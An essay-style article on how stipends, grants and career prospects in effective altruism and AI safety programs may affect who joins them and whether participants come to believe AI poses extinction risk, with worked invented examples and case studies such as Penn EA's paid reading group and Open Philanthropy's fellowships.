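# Stipends and career prospects as inducements in AI safety programs

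## How money could shape who joins an AI safety program and what they believe

AI safety programs are reading groups, courses and research fellowships in which people study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Since 2021, some have paid participants, usually with a stipend (a fixed sum for joining) rather than a salary. They often also offer career prospects, meaning the expectation that taking part will lead to a grant or a paid job in the field. Many of these programs introduce participants to the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe and that preventing this deserves priority (the "AI risk view"). Does the money draw in people who then adopt that view, or does it mainly support people who already held it?

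The AI risk view combines judgments of probability and importance, and the probability need not be high. Kauk (2026) observes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that human estimates vary widely. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Someone whose estimate is 5% can consistently hold the AI risk view, since a one-in-twenty chance of extinction is still very worrying. The best-known short version of the view, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, gives no probability: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

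The statement's organizers also wanted to make it widely known that a growing number of experts and public figures take the danger seriously. That is an appeal to numbers, and it has force only so far as the people counted reached their opinion by weighing reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student who studies the arguments unpaid ends up convinced 60% of the time if the AI risk view is correct and 20% of the time if it is mistaken. Her conviction then favors the view by three to one. Now suppose that money wins over half of the students whom the arguments leave unconvinced, and does so whether or not the view is correct. The 60% becomes 80%, the 20% becomes 60%, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.3. There are more believers, and each of them is weaker evidence. (None of this counts against the view itself. People can believe a true thing for a bad reason.)

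If pay only supports people who already believed, it doesn't change the ratio of believers to skeptics. But paid believers have time to write, teach and answer objections, while people who find the whole idea implausible mostly work on other things. An outsider may therefore meet many full-time advocates and few full-time critics, even if the money hasn't changed anyone's mind.

Suspicion about the money has reached national politics. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had claimed that a network of billionaires spent $1 billion manufacturing public distrust of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized a survey of AI researchers and noted that the group behind it, AI Impacts, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Knowing who the funder is gives a reason to look harder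 at how people came to their beliefs, but it does not establish how they did.

### The funders, and why they had so much to spend

Most of the early money and many of the early recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. The academic paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how EA, AI safety and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects) brought several communities together. It identifies four channels through which the ideas spread: online community-building (including career advice), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. So jobs and money helped spread the ideas from early on. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) noted that EA was also known for recruiting ambitious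 young people at elite universities.

Open Philanthropy is the largest of the funders. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It started funding AI safety in 2015. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

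The FTX Future Fund was newer and aimed to give money away faster. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI. According to its post *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the fund also gave 21 part-time grantmakers their own budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months.

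By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund was tiny, but it mattered to individuals because it made small grants to them directly. According to EA Funds, its parent body, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 until it closed in 2026, or about $43,000 per grant. The fund's managers recall in *Closing the LTFF* that few others were making AI safety grants when it started. Its remit covered humanity's long-run future, but in its last few years it dealt mostly with AI risk. It was also expanding in 2021. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report on one round of grants, forecast spending of $3–8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020.

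Money was plentiful in 2021 and 2022 because a few fortunes had grown very fast. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization within the movement, roughly estimated that the funds committed to effective altruist causes rose from perhaps $10 billion in 2015 to about $46 billion in July 2021. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy held $22.5 billion of this and the FTX team $16.5 billion. Much of the growth came in 2020 and 2021, during a boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Committed funds had grown by about 37% a year, while the movement's active membership, about 7,400 people, had grown by about 14% in the last year measured. Donors were giving away only about 1% of the committed funds each year.

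80,000 Hours illustrated the imbalance between money and people with numbers it described as semi-made-up. For 2015, it assumed $10 billion and 2,500 people. The money would yield $200 million a year in perpetuity, and employing 30% of the people at $100,000 each would cost $75 million, leaving a surplus of $125 million a year. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the yearly surplus would be $775 million. In the same article, 80,000 Hours guessed that the rest of an average member's career was worth between $1 million and $10 million, a range driven largely by outliers. Stipends would look cheap to a funder who believed anything like this. At the low end, $3,000 stipends pay for themselves if about one in 330 participants becomes an active member who would not have become one otherwise.

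The article warned that its total could easily be off by $10 billion and that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a crash. FTX failed outright in November 2022. In 2026, though, EA Funds was preparing for another wave of money, and cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give.

### Four things a payment can do

Money can act on a program's participants in at least four ways, and four invented people may help to keep them apart.

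Ines, a mathematics student, has worried about AI for two years. She wants to join a summer course on it but has to earn her rent in a warehouse. A stipend replaces those wages, so she joins. This is *enabling*, where money lets someone take part who wanted to but could not afford to. EA Funds was describing such people when it observed that applicants who cannot get a grant in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job, because "People need to eat and keep the lights on."

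Tom has never thought about AI risk. He sees a poster offering a few hundred dollars for some reading and discussion, a better rate than he usually gets for taking part in psychology experiments, and signs up. This is *attraction*, in which money brings in someone who would not otherwise have been interested.

Money works by *retention* when it keeps someone in a program they would otherwise have left. For example, Farah joins out of curiosity and wants to quit by the fourth week, but she stays because the program pays only those who finish.

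*Persuasion by money* happens when being paid, or hoping to be, makes a person readier to accept a view. Suppose Daniel arrives doubtful about AI risk and would leave doubtful if he had nothing to gain by changing his mind. But he would like a grant, and he has noticed that the people with grants all take the risk seriously. Without quite deciding to, he judges the arguments for the AI risk view less strictly than the objections, and by the last week he believes it. Daniel is sincere, whereas a student who merely writes the expected sentences in a grant application hasn't changed his opinion, although he might well look like a convert in a survey with names attached.

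Enabling, attraction and retention change who takes part in a program, and the money itself changes someone's mind only in the case of persuasion by money. The distinction is easy to miss because attraction often comes before a change of mind. Once Tom joins, he may read the arguments and find them good. The stipend is then among the causes of his belief, because he would never have met the arguments without it, but he was convinced by the arguments. His belief is as good evidence as that of an unpaid student who read the same texts and reached the same conclusion. If the syllabus was one-sided, that is a fault in both cases and has nothing to do with pay.

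Paying members to stay can make a program look less persuasive. In unpaid programs, bored and skeptical members tend to leave, so the people who remain are those who liked what they heard. If a stipend keeps the skeptics in the program, believers make up a smaller share of the people at the last meeting.

If money changes what participants believe, the effect seems more likely to come from the hoped-for job than from the stipend. A stipend is normally the same whatever the participant concludes, so it puts little pressure on the conclusion. A career in preventing a catastrophe is harder to reconcile with believing that the catastrophe is far-fetched.

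### An invented course, with and without pay

Suppose a university group can run the same course either unpaid or with a stipend. All the figures are invented. To keep them simple, assume that nobody drops out, that nobody who arrives convinced of the AI risk view abandons it, and that the 40 people who would take the unpaid course would also take the paid one and respond to it in the same way.

| | Unpaid course | Paid course |
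|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 100 |
| Already convinced on entry | 32 | 62 |
| Convinced at the end | 34 | 74 |
| Changed their minds | 2 | 12 |
| Share convinced at the end | 85% | 74% |

The organizer of the paid course can truthfully announce that 74% of graduates are convinced. An outsider learns very little from this, because 62 of the 74 were already convinced when they started and only 12 changed their minds. The unpaid course changed only two people's minds, although a higher share of its graduates, 85%, are convinced.

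Of the 12 who changed their minds, two would have come and done so without a stipend. The other 10 came only because of the pay. The stipend added 60 people in all: these 10, 30 who were already convinced, and 20 who remained unconvinced. The paid course therefore produces 40 more convinced graduates than the unpaid one, but only 10 more convinced people overall, because the other 30 already held the belief and would have kept it without the course.

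Nothing here shows that pay itself persuaded anybody. A third of the unconvinced newcomers changed their minds (10 of 30), compared with a quarter of the unconvinced regulars (two of eight), but one more convert among the regulars would have made their rate the higher of the two. The 10 newcomers may have responded to the reading, as the two regulars did. Newcomers may also have had more to learn.

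The organizer could see the same entry and exit survey results even if the regulars responded differently to the paid and unpaid versions. In this scenario, the paid course still has 100 participants, with 62 convinced at the start and 74 at the end, but all eight unconvinced regulars change their minds and only four newcomers do. Six of those regulars would not have changed their minds on the unpaid course. Something about the paid version persuaded them, perhaps the money or the larger group it attracted.

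### The three facts an answer requires

Judging how money affected who joined a program and what they believed requires knowing what participants believed before they entered, what they would have done without the pay, and how a comparison group fared.

Kestin and Soares studied an event with no stipend, and their results show how much it matters who joins. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard and took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of the physics department. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of about two people. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates,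 only about 40% had agreed. If the organizers had surveyed the audience only after the event and compared the result with the 2024 figure, they might have concluded that an hour's talk had shifted opinion by 56 percentage points.

The talk had some effect that doesn't show up in a count of yes and no answers. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, and the mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the 10 people who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. This is roughly what one would expect of Tom, and no money was involved. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the change may reflect social pressure, since people had just heard a case for one answer.

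It is hard to find out what participants would have done without pay. A program can ask them, but they have to guess, and few people like to say they came for the money. They may also suspect that their answer will affect their next application. Behavior is better evidence when it is available, such as whether the number or kind of applicants changes after a program cuts its stipend.

Measuring a course's effect on belief requires a comparison group of similar people who did not take it, while measuring the effect of pay requires similar people who took the same course unpaid. Assigning stipends by lottery would be the cleanest way to form the unpaid group. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, but this matters less over a single evening, when little else could have happened to the audience between the two surveys. Over a ten-week course, participants follow the news about AI, talk to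 friends and try new models, any of which may shift their views.

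## A $500 reading group at the University of Pennsylvania

In autumn 2021 Penn EA, the effective altruism group at the University of Pennsylvania, paid students $500 to take part in its introductory reading group, apparently for the first time. In such a course, which EA groups call an "intro fellowship", participants do set reading and meet weekly in small groups with a facilitator for eight weeks. Kwa, in *Penn EA Residency Takeaways*, counted about 30 participants that November, so the stipends would have cost about $15,000 if everyone finished. Lin (2021), then co-president of Penn EA, estimated in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* that a course like this takes a participant about 24 hours, which makes the pay about $21 an hour.

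The course was a general introduction to EA that covered the movement's way of thinking and its main causes, including AI risk. Penn EA paid nobody to study AI risk in particular, so the case bears only indirectly on how people come to hold the AI risk view. It is useful mainly because organizers, one of whom had just run a paid course, argued in public about how the money would affect a reading group.

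### The case for paying readers

At the end of that semester, Scher (2021) proposed in *We should be paying Intro Fellows* that EA groups pay participants as a norm. Scher wrote it because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports student groups, did not regard stipends as a group expense and had declined to fund them for a program Scher was running.

Scher first argued that a stipend would enable more students to take part. Students who assume they can't spare the time may reconsider if they see that the course pays, and poorer students have the most to gain. Scher also wanted to make the stipend depend on finishing, so that more people would finish. Scher conceded that money does not generally raise college completion rates, but thought it might work better over a few weeks. Paid participants might also put in more effort, and their families might take the course more seriously,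 as one participant had told Scher.

Scher also objected to the word "fellowship", which elsewhere usually means funded study or research. Scher, who later became an organizer, had found it so odd that Stanford's EA fellowship was unpaid that joining was "pretty much a toss up". Several people who commented on the proposal agreed that the name was misleading but thought the solution was to change it. A weekly discussion of readings is a seminar, and people don't generally expect to be paid for attending one.

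Scher thought the cost was small compared with the likely benefit. EA organizations had valued their most recent hire at a median of $77,000 to $307,000 a year. Even at the bottom of that range, one extra hire would be worth 154 stipends of $500 in the first year. This comparison holds only if the stipend led to the hire, and an organizer at Georgia Tech replied that the people who go on to such jobs would probably have joined without being paid.

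Scher also worried that money might draw in people with no interest in EA, and that paying students to read moral arguments could look like buying converts. Scher suggested calling the money a stipend, keeping the sum moderate, asking for a weekly summary or a small research project, and having facilitators thank people who criticized EA. Scher admitted that these measures would do little about what a participant's friends and family might think. Scher was more confident about paying students for whom money was a barrier than about paying everyone.

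### Paying people to stay

One of Penn EA's organizers, replying to Scher point by point, thought the argument about access had merit but asked whether optional financial aid would work instead. The organizer added that students might feel bad about applying for aid, especially to a group devoted to altruism. The organizer disagreed outright with Scher about completion. In the organizer's experience, a reading group often ends up with one person who is engaged and three to five who clearly are not. After the second or third week, the organizer would have liked to tell the others that they were welcome to stop coming. The organizer argued that paying for completion instead leads people with no plans to take the ideas seriously to keep attending out of obligation, which makes the discussion duller and the meetings a chore for the one person who cares.

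The organizer worried more about these people than about students who sign up for the money, and so considered retention a bigger problem than attraction at $500. A stipend of around $5,000, or over $200 an hour, would have made the organizer worry more about attraction. This is one person's impression, but the organizer had facilitated the paid meetings.

Paying students only on completion supports the worry, because the incentive to stay grows each week. Suppose that the whole $500 depends on finishing and that each week takes three hours. A student deciding whether to start is offered $500 for 24 hours of work, or $21 an hour. After three weeks, 15 hours remain, so staying is worth $33 an hour. Before the last meeting, it is worth $167 an hour. The incentive to stay is therefore strongest once students have seen enough of the course to know if they dislike it. Paying $62.50 a week would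 keep the rate at $21 an hour throughout.

Weekly pay would also serve Scher's first aim better. A student like Ines needs money for rent during the course, but a completion payment arrives when the course is over. A completion payment is better suited to keeping bored students from dropping out than to helping poor students take part.

Paying bored students to stay may also do some good, since someone who leaves in week three misses the arguments in weeks four to eight. Lin, whose main complaint was that eight-week courses are too slow, acknowledged that a long course gives participants time to learn new things and change their minds. Suppose a group has one keen member and four bored ones who would leave after week three without the stipend. Paying them to stay adds 20 attendances. If, to use invented figures, the extra meetings give each bored member a 5% chance of being persuaded, the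 group can expect to gain 0.2 converts. But if being among bored students cuts the keen member's chance of staying with EA from 70% to 50%, the expected loss is also 0.2, which cancels the gain. The organizer is right if keen students are easily put off or if bored students rarely listen, but nobody measured either.

The argument also doesn't distinguish students who haven't done the reading and are waiting for the hour to end from students who have done it and think it is mistaken. The first group makes the discussion worse, but the second may well improve it, and its members are the people a reading group most needs if it is to hear objections. Lin observed that people who "just aren't that interested" naturally drop off, often to the benefit of the discussion, but counted among them those who keep pressing a cause of their own. A reading group that is glad to see both kinds of student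 leave will have livelier meetings, but by the last week its members will agree more than its arguments justify.

Columbia University Effective Altruism, a student group, took the approach that Penn's organizer preferred. It let participants leave its AI safety reading group after the second week with no hard feelings, partly so that those who stayed would have a good discussion.

### Objections to the look of it, and a change of mind

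Other commenters worried more about how the payments would look. One, from another student group, thought applicants might ask why a student club had so much money and whether EA was a cult. The commenter suggested an advertisement that began with the wish to help others and mentioned the $500 only near the end. That might protect the group's reputation, and it would probably also attract fewer students looking for easy money.

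Participants at Penn asked why anyone would pay them to learn about EA. The organizer found these conversations productive, and explained that funders invest in student groups because some participants go on to important careers in fields such as AI alignment, biosecurity and animal welfare. The explanation generally seemed to persuade people. Students also learned from it that funders valued these careers highly, and the hope of such a career could put more pressure on their beliefs than the $500 did.

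The organizer at Georgia Tech wanted to use a very easy application to help only those who could not otherwise take part, or who would find it stressful to give up several hours a week. This commenter argued that a sum small enough to give everyone would not let anybody cut back much on paid work. That seems too strong at Penn's rate, which would replace three hours' wages in many student jobs, though only after the course had ended. The same commenter warned that checking whether people had earned their stipends would take up organizers' time. A second commenter thought reading groups "a weird place to start" and would rather have paid tutors, offered prizes or rewarded people who recruited others to EA jobs. A third advised anyone considering stipends to clear them with funders first, since CEA did not list them among a group's common expenses.

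In January 2023 Scher added a note at the top of the proposal that reversed its conclusion to "We should not be paying Intro Fellows" and cited the comments as part of the reason. General criticism of EA's spending had grown in the meantime. The comments offered experience and argument but no figures on the effects of the payments.

### A trial without a result

Penn EA's organizers planned to write up how the stipends had worked, and the organizer at Georgia Tech advised other groups to wait for that account before deciding whether to offer stipends. It seems never to have been published, and the group did not last long enough to repeat the trial. Kwa, who had helped revive Penn EA in September 2021, later reported that there was "basically no Penn EA group right now". Of about six people who had helped run it, three had left the university, two to look for talent for the wider movement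 and one to prepare for direct work on a cause.

The effect of the stipend would have been hard to isolate even in a careful write-up. Penn EA had been dormant before that autumn, so it had no recent unpaid course for comparison. Kwa and another visiting organizer had also spent about 300 hours over three weeks reviving the group, much of it at a stall on campus. They collected about 900 email addresses there and roughly one application to the course per hour, so a large intake could have been due as much to the stall as to the $500.

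The group was also small, with 30 participants. An organizer elsewhere later estimated that only 2–10% of students who start an intro fellowship stay engaged with EA afterwards, which would be about one to three people in a group this size. Even if the stipend had doubled or halved that rate, the difference would have been hard to distinguish from chance. A count of applications and a short survey of beliefs at the start would have been more informative, especially if Penn EA had mentioned the stipend in only some of its advertisements.

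Interviewing applicants more carefully might not have kept out people who came for the money. *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective* recommended the criteria used to select applicants for an EA course at Yale and two other universities, but the organizers withdrew the advice when they found that their choices had not predicted who would stay engaged.

### Paid courses on AI safety

The closest equivalent on AI safety itself seems to be Introduction to ML Safety, an online course on machine learning (ML) safety with weekly readings and discussion. The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* offered $1,000 to those who completed it in autumn 2022. The course was a shortened version of ML Safety Scholars, the center's paid summer program, and required more work than Penn's reading group because participants also watched lectures and did written assignments.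 The center's *Skill up in ML for AI safety* offered $500 for the next round, and its *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* offered the same amount the following summer but expected more hours.

| Course | Stipend | Expected hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn EA intro fellowship, autumn 2021 | $500 | about 24 | about $21 |
| Introduction to ML Safety, autumn 2022 | $1,000 | at least 40 | up to $25 |
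| Introduction to ML Safety, February–April 2023 | $500 | at least 40 | up to $12.50 |
| Introduction to ML Safety, June–August 2023 | $500 | 40–80 | $6.25–12.50 |

The center said the payments in its first two rounds were meant to enable people to take part, by making the program more inclusive and removing financial barriers. Applicants also needed a background in deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI) and some university-level mathematics. Many people with those skills could earn more than $25 an hour elsewhere, so the money was less likely to be what attracted them. But the first round included a track for people new to AI safety, which promised to familiarize them with the debate over extinction risk. Unlike the Penn group, this track offered newcomers money to study the AI risk view.

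The terms also created two comparisons of the kind that Penn lacked. In the first round, the Center for AI Safety could pay only people eligible to work in the United States, so anyone else who joined took the same course unpaid. The cut to $500 allowed a second comparison, between rounds. Both comparisons would be confounded, because students abroad differ from American ones in more than their pay, and because OpenAI released ChatGPT between the first and second rounds, which gave many more people a reason to be curious about AI.

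Other AI safety reading groups have offered food or nothing. *Announcing Key Phenomena in AI Risk* advertised a 2023 series as free of charge. According to AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, a Harvard student group provided lunch or dinner at its in-person meetings and set aside time during them for the reading. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, has done much the same. Reading during the meeting is a cheap substitute for a stipend because it makes it easier for busy students to take part and offers little to someone who only wants money.

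Groups that pay have tended to pay the people running the discussions, as one of Scher's critics had recommended. CAISH, in Cambridge, England, paid its facilitators for two hours a week. Penn had an AI safety group that was active until late 2024. Two students have since set out to restart it, and *Help re-start AI Safety at UPenn* mentions funding from a fellowship that the two students were joining.

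## Funded careers and free spending in student groups, 2022

Penn EA paid its readers $500, but a few months later a student who took AI risk seriously could expect much more. By spring 2022, EA groups were giving members free books and restaurant dinners and taking them on all-expenses-paid retreats. The movement also flew students to conferences, sometimes across the Atlantic. Students who wanted to do more could earn money by running a group, apply for a grant toward their studies and, if all went well, move on to a funded job.

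### Paid organizers

In 2022 Open Philanthropy launched the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid people to run student groups on EA, AI safety and related subjects. In the United States, it offered undergraduates $45,000–80,000 a year for full-time work, and other organizers $60,000–95,000. Groups could also get money for expenses, commonly $2,000–40,000 a year.

Few undergraduates probably earned that much. The fellowship paid part-time organizers in proportion to their hours, and most grants covered 15 hours a week or less. If a full-time year is 2,080 hours, the undergraduate rates come to about $22–38 an hour, so ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would pay roughly $6,500–11,500. Group budgets were often modest too. After Lizka (2023) opened a discussion of the press coverage in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee gave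 a typical American group's budget as about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for software and $3,000 for a retreat. The employee also said that student activities made up under 5% of the nearly half a billion dollars Open Philanthropy had spent on AI and related work in eight years.

Organizers did not formally have to hold the AI risk view to get funding. Bergal and Zabel, who explained the program for Open Philanthropy in August 2022, looked for organizers who were open-minded, understood their group's subject and wouldn't put people off. They added caring about the group to the list after a reader pointed out that it was missing. EA groups focused on present-day problems were also eligible. By that August, the program had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had assessed.

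Bergal encouraged organizers to apply for funding even if they would have done the same work as volunteers. She thought that pay generally improved the work and showed other students that they could organize without making huge sacrifices. Zabel wanted to make building the movement "a highly compelling career path". In surveys of people doing work that Open Philanthropy valued highly, student groups had received about 4–5% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA sources for the path they were on. Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average.

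Zabel also saw a danger that higher pay would attract more organizers who didn't share the funder's goals, including some who pretended to. Zabel had no objection in principle to mercenary organizers, because "we're funding work, not feelings". But an organizer's results are hard to measure, and a mercenary one may leave for a better offer or quietly use the group for something else. But Zabel had also heard that low pay had put off some promising people.

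### The Century Fellowship

A few people could get much more. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*, fellows received at least $100,000 a year for two years, $10,000 a year for personal development, and funding for conference travel. Fellows who supported student groups automatically got $100,000 a year for group expenses. The fellowship was open to people early in their careers who wanted to work on problems affecting the long-term future, and applicants did not need a definite project. Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to be well placed afterwards for a job or further funding. The fellowship did not cover tuition, but a separate program for people developing or changing their careers did.

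Under the fellowship's terms, fellows who lost interest in its goals could leave with three more months' funding. Someone who did so halfway through the first year would keep $75,000 of the basic award and give up the other $125,000. But the goals were broad enough that a fellow who stopped worrying about AI could switch to preventing pandemics and lose no funding.

Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* lists eight people and a total of $1,889,027. The Atlas Fellowship, a program for school students, paid for one of them, so the total averages about $270,000 for each of the other seven over two years. Most of the eight had already worked on AI risk or run EA groups. One was taking leave from a mathematics degree at Columbia to work on AI safety. People with records like these were probably convinced before they applied, but the prospect of such funding may have affected students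 who were still undecided.

Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications in September 2023 because it had come to think that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases. It said this was a bigger factor in the decision than recent changes in available funding.

### Scholarships before university

The Atlas Fellowship was for students who had not yet started university. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, the founders' announcement of April 2022, offered about 100 students aged 14–19 a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer program in California. The money was prominent in the publicity, and an advertisement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *For high schoolers* (2022) listed the scholarship before the program. The announcement also drew a question about the $500 reward for nominating a student whom Atlas later accepted. The founders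 said they wanted to free talented students from worrying about money, deadlines and prestige.

Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $5 million in March 2022, and the FTX Future Fund gave another $5 million. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million that December and $2 million in April 2023.

AI risk was only part of the program, but one fellow recalled that the application involved analyzing an essay on it. The fellow thought the $50,000 scholarship gave applicants a strong incentive to understand the essay's argument and build a thoughtful objection to it. If that is right, the scholarship rewarded careful reading whether or not applicants agreed with the essay. The fellow also pointed out that students had secured the money before the summer program began, so they were free to ignore what it taught.

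One of the founders polled the fellows about a possible full scholarship for university, and another fellow reported the results. Of 50–60 respondents, seven had parents who were paying for everything, nine already had full scholarships, and thirty-six said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their borrowing. A skeptic replied that anyone who thought the poll might lead to a full scholarship had an incentive to say yes. The poll also doesn't show what effect the first $50,000 had. A critic guessed, without data, that $25,000 would have drawn 80–90% of the same applicants.

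Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for its second year. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* described a core course on reasoning, markets and mathematical modeling, with the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) as one of several electives. Comparing the two years' applicants would have helped show what the extra $40,000 bought. Atlas closed in November 2023, saying that funding conditions had changed, that its programs had done less good than it expected, and that some of its staff thought they could achieve more by working on AI safety.

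### How money might bend judgment

In April 2022 a member of the movement, George Rosenfeld, set out the case that all this spending could distort what people believed. Open Philanthropy (2024), which later hired Rosenfeld, cited another part of the same essay, on how the spending looked to outsiders. The argument about belief concerns longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority, which many in EA gave as their reason for working on AI risk. It runs roughly as follows:

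1. Money, travel and jobs go disproportionately to people who accept longtermism.
2. Students notice this.
3. People who stand to gain from a belief tend to judge the arguments for it leniently and the arguments against it strictly.
4. Students will therefore examine longtermism less critically, and will be slower to leave if they have doubts.
5. If enough people do this, the movement's confidence in longtermism will depend less on its members' independent judgment and more on that of the few grantmakers who decide where the money goes.

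Rosenfeld contrasted this with the movement's early years, when joining usually meant giving away part of one's income and facing disapproval. Most who joined anyway had presumably thought hard and been convinced. By 2022, a first-year student who liked a free book about EA could learn that running a longtermist group came with pay and trips around the world. That student might not spend long looking for flaws in longtermism.

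The first premise needs qualifying because Open Philanthropy would also fund organizers who were not longtermists. But the argument depends on what students thought would be rewarded. A former organizer at another university was "quite certain" that they could get money from the Centre for Effective Altruism by falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety. They would not do it, but they saw an incentive to, whether or not the claim would have worked.

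Rosenfeld supported the third premise with psychological research on motivated reasoning, including a study in which financial incentives changed people's moral judgments. This research makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how large it was among students in EA. Rosenfeld thought longtermism was especially vulnerable to the effect because its philosophy is complex and its projects give little feedback. A mistaken belief that a research program is making extinction less likely will take longer to discover than a mistaken belief that a bridge is sound.

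Rosenfeld acknowledged that grantmakers might have been careful enough to keep the incentives good. But the movement would then be relying on a few people's judgment, and the people they funded might find it awkward to say when the grantmakers were wrong. Rosenfeld's remedies included telling recipients explicitly that a grant did not require them to agree with the funder.

### Converts or pretenders

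A reply that appeared soon afterwards argued that the main danger came from people who shared none of the movement's values and saw it as a source of easy money. The author called this "grift". If half the money went to such people and nothing else changed, the movement would lose only half its effectiveness, but the author expected the problem to get worse. People who care only about money and power put all their effort into getting them, so they tend to win promotions and grants. They then have reason to hide information that would expose them and to prefer colleagues like themselves, while honest people find the place unpleasant and leave. The author thought that without countermeasures, the share of grift would approach 100%.

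The argument drew largely on big companies, where managers can control what their superiors hear. Critics replied that grantmakers turned down many applicants, that projects eventually had to show results, and that a determined fraudster could make more money elsewhere. One suggested that most grifters start out working honestly on a project that doesn't succeed, find that shading the truth a little keeps the money coming, and do it again. The author had little direct evidence, mainly secondhand reports that people could get free things by saying a few of the right words, and a conversation with one grant recipient who admitted that the project was a poor fit for the donor's goals.

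The two arguments imply different behavior. Daniel, the invented student who talks himself into the AI risk view because he would like a grant, sincerely believes it. He will say so in an anonymous survey, work on the problem when nobody is checking, and probably keep believing it for some time after the money runs out. Someone who is pretending will express the view only where a funder might hear, do just enough work to get the grant renewed, and drop the subject when the grants stop.

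Much of Rosenfeld's evidence fits pretending better than motivated reasoning, because the people involved knew what they thought. Several organizers had told Rosenfeld that they were unconvinced by longtermism but followed the money, and others had talked, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be in EA for a free trip. Motivated reasoning is much harder to detect in conversation, since anyone affected would say they found the arguments persuasive.

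The remedies also conflict. Screening applicants for commitment may keep out pretenders, but it makes commitment more valuable to someone like Daniel. If funders ignore applicants' opinions, Daniel has less reason to change his and nobody needs to pretend, but the money may go to people who don't care whether the work succeeds.

### The case for spending more

One of the movement's founders, a philosopher who had lent it his £7,000 savings early on, agreed that money might lead people to believe whatever helped them get funded. He suspected that too much deference to people considered especially clever was a bigger problem. He suggested having more independent funders, so that someone with an unorthodox idea could apply to several. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little, and observed that critics attack organizations for wasting money but hardly ever blame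 anyone for not founding one that ought to exist.

He illustrated the point with a retreat that costs $200 per person. If attending gives someone better than a one in 500,000 chance of going on to earn and donate $100 million, the expected donations exceed the cost. He thought the real chance was far higher, partly because of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune he estimated at $24 billion. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed that November, which removed the most impressive example, but the expected donations would exceed $200 even if the chance were much smaller than he thought.

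The calculation is a better response to the charge of waste than to Rosenfeld's objection, because it counts donations but not any effect of the retreat on attendees' judgment. The founder considered the risk to their judgment separately but did not estimate it. A retreat could easily pay for itself in donations and still leave attendees less able to tell whether the donations were going to the right place.

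After a retreat in spring 2022, Harvard's EA group asked participants in an anonymous survey how uncomfortable the spending had made them, on a scale from 1 to 10. All 18 respondents answered the question, with a mean of 3.1 and a median of 3. The most common answer was 1 and the highest was 9. The organizer who reported the results thought it quite possible that the person who answered 9 had misread the scale. If that person meant 2, the mean would be about 2.7. The survey also asked whether the retreat made participants feel more or less like joining the EA community, and the mean answer was 8.3.

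The organizer acknowledged that the survey was biased because everyone surveyed had accepted a free retreat. Students who found the idea distasteful had probably stayed home. The survey suggests that the spending did not bother most attendees, but people who are comfortable having their expenses paid may be no better than anyone else at noticing whether it affects their opinions.

### What organizers saw

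A student who started an EA group at the University of Illinois in spring 2022 spent much time assuring people that the amount of money the group received was not suspicious. The student had first encountered EA money through an online science quiz for schools, which offered $28,000 in prizes and paid its question readers $25 an hour. The explanation going around was that Open Philanthropy valued one person's switch to AI safety research at $20 million. At that value, a $100,000 quiz with about 800 participants would justify its cost if it had a 0.5% chance of producing one switch. The student later thought the $20 million applied only to a very good researcher. Another person remembered an average closer to $3 million, which would raise the required chance to about 3.3%.

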